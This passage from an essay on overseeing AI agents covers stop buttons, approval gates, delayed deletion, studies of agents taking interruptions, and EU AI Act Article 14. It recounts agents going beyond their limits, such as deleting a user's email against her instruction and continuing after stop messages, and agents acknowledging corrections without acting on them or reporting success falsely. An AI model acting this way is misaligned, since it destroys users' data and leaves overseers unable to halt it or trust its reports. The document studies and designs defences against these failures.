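In Yue's case, the simplest protection was a narrower permission. She wanted suggestions, and an agent can make those with a login that reads mail but can't delete it. The agent could then have lost her instruction without harming anything. An agent that needs to delete things should have a real approval gate. The release notes in OpenClaw (2026) list several repairs to its command approvals, so OpenClaw had a feature of this kind at about that time, but Yue does not mention using it.

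Developers could also have the software copy the user's standing instructions back into the conversation after every compaction. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but the model can still misread or ignore them.

Rules enforced in software are cruder than instructions given in words. A program can easily block every deletion, but "leave anything that looks personal" is harder to enforce because it takes judgement about each message. Users will still give such instructions in conversation, so the software rules should cover the few actions that would do lasting damage if the agent forgot an instruction. As the PocketOS deletion showed, the rules also have to cover every way the agent could take those actions.

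A stop sent as a chat message has the same weakness as Yue's first instruction, because both are just text for the model to read. Yue explained in her posts how the agent lost the instruction to wait, but not why her later messages failed. The agent may have read them and carried on, or the software may have held them until the agent finished, as some of OpenClaw's settings still do with ordinary messages. Either way, a stop that didn't depend on the model would have avoided the problem. It would also work on an agent that had learned to avoid interruptions.

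### From the stop button to a halted process

In OpenClaw's documentation from later in 2026, a message that arrives while the agent is working "steers" the agent by default, which means that the software passes the message to the model at the next opportunity. A tool call that is already running normally finishes first, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*. If the agent asked for several calls in sequence and at least one has started, the software skips those that have not. If the agent asked for them in parallel, they all run.

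Suppose the storage agent has asked to delete ten volumes, and the engineer writes "leave those alone" while the second deletion is running. If the deletions run one at a time, two volumes are lost and the software skips the other eight, but if they run in parallel, all ten are lost. In both cases the model then reads the message and decides what to do next, which might be to try again. According to the documentation, a request to stop in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped".

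The software handles a real stop command separately, cancelling the run itself and reporting the outcome. Users can type /stop or send, as a message on its own, one of the phrases listed in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. All three of Yue's wordings are now on that list. Version 2026.2.24, dated a day after her posts, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The release notes don't name her, but the timing and wording suggest her experience prompted the change.

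Checking messages against a list of stop phrases is still a fragile way to stop an agent. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the list, so the software would presumably treat it as an ordinary message. People in a hurry do not look up the approved wording. A stop button that is always visible on the phone avoids the problem.

After the command arrives, the software has to deal with everything the agent has set in motion:

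- Work waiting in the queue comes first. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes a session-wide stop that cancels waiting tasks before the active ones. In the opposite order, ending the active task could let the next one start.
- The agent may have started helper agents. In OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, a stop in the main chat also ends the helpers and any helpers they started themselves.
- Commands running in the background may outlive the agent's turn. OpenClaw's instructions for ending one are to ask the agent to do it, which is little use when the agent is the problem.
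- Some commands have already left the computer. Once the cloud provider has accepted a deletion, only the provider can cancel it.

Restarting the software is not a reliable way to stop an agent. OpenClaw can automatically resume helper agents that a restart interrupted. This is convenient after a routine update, but alarming if someone restarted the software to stop the agents. An explicit stop avoids this problem because OpenClaw treats it as final.

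The engineer also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't rely on the agent's own software, in case that software has crashed or hung. Revoking the agent's access token at the cloud provider would block further commands, including those from forgotten helpers and background scripts, but would not recall commands the provider had already accepted. The screen should show "stopping" until every part has confirmed that it has ended, and list any that haven't. These are inferences from how the software works, and a company can check them by pressing the button during a test run and counting the commands that still get through.

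### How agents respond when people interrupt them

Often the overseer wants to correct the agent rather than end its work. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents take such corrections. They rewrote 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a forum, so that the first request in each was incomplete or wrong. An interruption then added a requirement, revised a mistake or retracted an unnecessary detail. The interruption came once the agent had taken 60 per cent as many actions as in an earlier, uninterrupted run.

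The table gives the results for additions, calculated from the published counts. It compares them with the same model's results when it never received the addition.

| Model | Tasks completed without the addition | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
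| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

Agents used the new information, mostly within their first ten actions after receiving it. Revisions mattered even more, raising the share of tasks the three Claude models completed from at most 5 per cent to between 37 and 54 per cent. Retractions made less difference, because agents that were never told about them often succeeded anyway.

Even the best model failed almost half the time. The interruption didn't cause all of those failures, because the tasks are hard and an agent given the full request from the start would fail some of them. The models date from 2025, and current ones are probably better.

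An agent may acknowledge a correction without acting on it, a failure that is particularly relevant to oversight. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start from Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the unsuccessful run, the agent may acknowledge the change, but it leaves the old starting point in the "From" box and reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it edits the box, has the site recalculate the route and only then answers. Similarly, an agent that replies "understood, I will keep that volume" may still have the volume on its list of things to delete, so the overseer should check the list.

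Several corrections in a row mostly helped, because each contained something the agent needed. With three interruptions, Opus completed 42 per cent of tasks, up from 21 per cent with one. DeepSeek's completion rate fell slightly between the second and third interruptions, which Zou and colleagues treat as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones. But the drop was one task out of 165 and could easily be chance.

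In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models partway through reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. They let a model finish reasoning, then replayed the reasoning up to a point between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through and inserted an interruption. Some interruptions forced the model to answer at once, some were requests to hurry, and others changed the problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the change to the problem came late in the reasoning.

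Wu and colleagues describe three ways in which the models went wrong:

- After an order to stop reasoning and answer, models sometimes continued to reason inside the answer, which could be ten times as long as usual. The researchers call this reasoning leakage.
- When asked to hurry, some models gave up reasoning altogether and answered wrongly. This "panic" accounted for over 90 per cent of the new errors under time pressure.
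- When the problem changed, models often failed to check the new information and build it into their reasoning. About 80 per cent of the errors after updates were of this kind, which the researchers call self-doubt.

Adding a short prompt solved the problem with updates on the easier mathematics and reduced it on the harder problems. The main tests used fairly small, openly available models without tools, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial agent. Reasoning leakage is still a useful warning for designers, because closing off one channel did not make the model stop what it was doing. The software can always end the process by no longer running the model.

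The two experiments are better evidence about redirecting an agent than about stopping it, because neither measured how often an agent obeys a plain order to stop. They suggest that a correction in the chat is too unreliable to depend on when the next action could do lasting damage. In that case, it is safer to stop the agent, correct the request and start again from a known state. This repeats some work, but that is a small loss compared with deleting the wrong volume.

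### What should happen after a stop

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new problems. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database. It copies the records, checks the copy, switches the company's website to the new database and deletes the old one. Stopping it after the copying is harmless because the website still uses the old database, but stopping it halfway through the switch could leave some pages saving bookings in one database and some in the other.

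Designers can avoid most of this by dividing the work so that every step ends in a state the company could tolerate for a few days. For steps that must not stop halfway, they can use transactions, which many databases offer and which apply a group of changes completely or not at all. The overseer might then have two buttons. One halts everything immediately, for when the current step is doing the harm. The other lets the agent finish the current step and then stops it.

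The software should then show the engineer which commands finished, which never started and which have an unknown result, because the provider may have carried out a command whose reply never arrived. This list should come from the software's and the provider's records, since agents can report success when they have failed. Yue's agent admitted its mistake, apologised and promised not to repeat it. That promise was part of a conversation, so a later compaction could remove it just as easily as the first instruction.

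Undoing the work takes new actions, and some of them can do damage. If the agent restores an old backup over the live database, it wipes out every booking made since the backup. The agent should therefore propose the repairs and wait for approval, even if it had permission to do the original task alone. When nobody can undo an action, the remaining option is to compensate for it, for instance by writing to a customer who received the wrong email.

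### Announcing an action or making it reversible

All of this is easier when the original action was reversible, which depends partly on the agent's tools. Chen and colleagues point out that two sets of actions can look equally capable but differ greatly in how much damage they can do and how easily people can reverse it. Designers have three common ways to stage an action so that its effect comes later or not at all.

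| Method | What it does | If nobody is paying attention | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes an email or a code change, and a person sends or applies it | Nothing happens | People send drafts without reading them |
| Dry run | The software lists what a command would change without changing it | No protection unless something holds the real command | The situation changes before the real run |
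| Delayed deletion | The data disappears from use, but the provider keeps it for a set time | Someone can restore the data once they miss it | Nobody misses it in time |

A draft is an approval gate where the person reviews the finished work. A dry run adds facts to an announcement, such as the number of files a clean-up would remove, but it doesn't make the clean-up reversible. Delayed deletion, like the 30-day disconnection described earlier, makes mistakes obvious when people find data missing, so nobody has to predict the harm.

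The earlier storage example, with its expected loss of $100 per unprotected deletion, shows how much this can matter. An announcement to a reviewer who catches a share q of harmful deletions leaves 100 × (1 − q). With delayed deletion, let d be the probability that someone notices the loss before the time runs out, and v the share of the damage that remains after recovery. The expected loss is then

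100 × [dv + (1 − d)],

and delayed deletion is the better protection whenever

d(1 − v) > q.

Suppose people notice 95 per cent of wrongly deleted volumes within 30 days, and the outage accounts for 3 per cent of the full loss. Delaying the deletion then leaves an expected loss of $7.85. Announcing it instead leaves an expected loss of $50 if the reviewer catches half of the harmful deletions, and $86.40 if the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did. All the inputs except the 13.6 per cent are invented, but the gap is so wide that they could be well off and delayed deletion would still have the lower expected loss.

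With delayed deletion in place, an announcement to the better reviewer would prevent only about $4 more in losses but cost about $11. The agent should therefore delete the volume into a 30-day store without announcing it.

The answer changes for data that people rarely use. If a volume holds tax records the company opens once a year, the chance that anyone notices the deletion within 30 days may be only 30 per cent. Delayed deletion then leaves a loss of about $71, and it is preferable to announce the deletion to the better reviewer. A longer delay would also help, but it would use more storage.

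Delayed deletion is also wrong when data has to disappear at once, such as a password the agent published by mistake. Nothing similar can undo a payment to a fraudster or a message the recipient has read. A mail program can hold an outgoing message for thirty seconds, but that is a veto window, with all the problems of a short one. The agent therefore still needs to announce actions that reveal information or move money out of reach before it takes them.

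### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state", and to override or reverse its output. The article does not require a system to announce its actions in advance.

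These rules do not apply yet. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas the law lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

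Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. That depends on whether the agent is a certain kind of regulated product, or part of one, or is meant for a listed area such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that sorts email or tidies cloud storage would usually meet neither condition, so Article 14 probably would not have covered Yue's case.

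### When there is no safe state

The legal phrase "a safe state" presupposes that such a state exists. A driverless car that halts in a motorway lane may cause a crash. Stopping an agent halfway through isolating a failing server may leave the rest of the network exposed. Stopping an agent after a payment has left the bank or a confidential file has reached a stranger does not undo the action.

This is a sound objection to relying on a stop button, and the answer depends on the case. When leaving a job unfinished is dangerous, the stop should hand control to something else. A car can switch to a simpler program that steers it to the hard shoulder, and the network agent can hand over to a fixed procedure or an engineer who is already on duty. The company has to build and test that fallback before the agent starts work.

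When an action cannot be undone, the last safe state is the one before it begins. The software should therefore hold the action before the commit point until somebody approves it, and the announcement should state that nobody can stop it afterwards. If waiting for approval would be just as dangerous, people have to set limits on the agent in advance or keep it away from that system.
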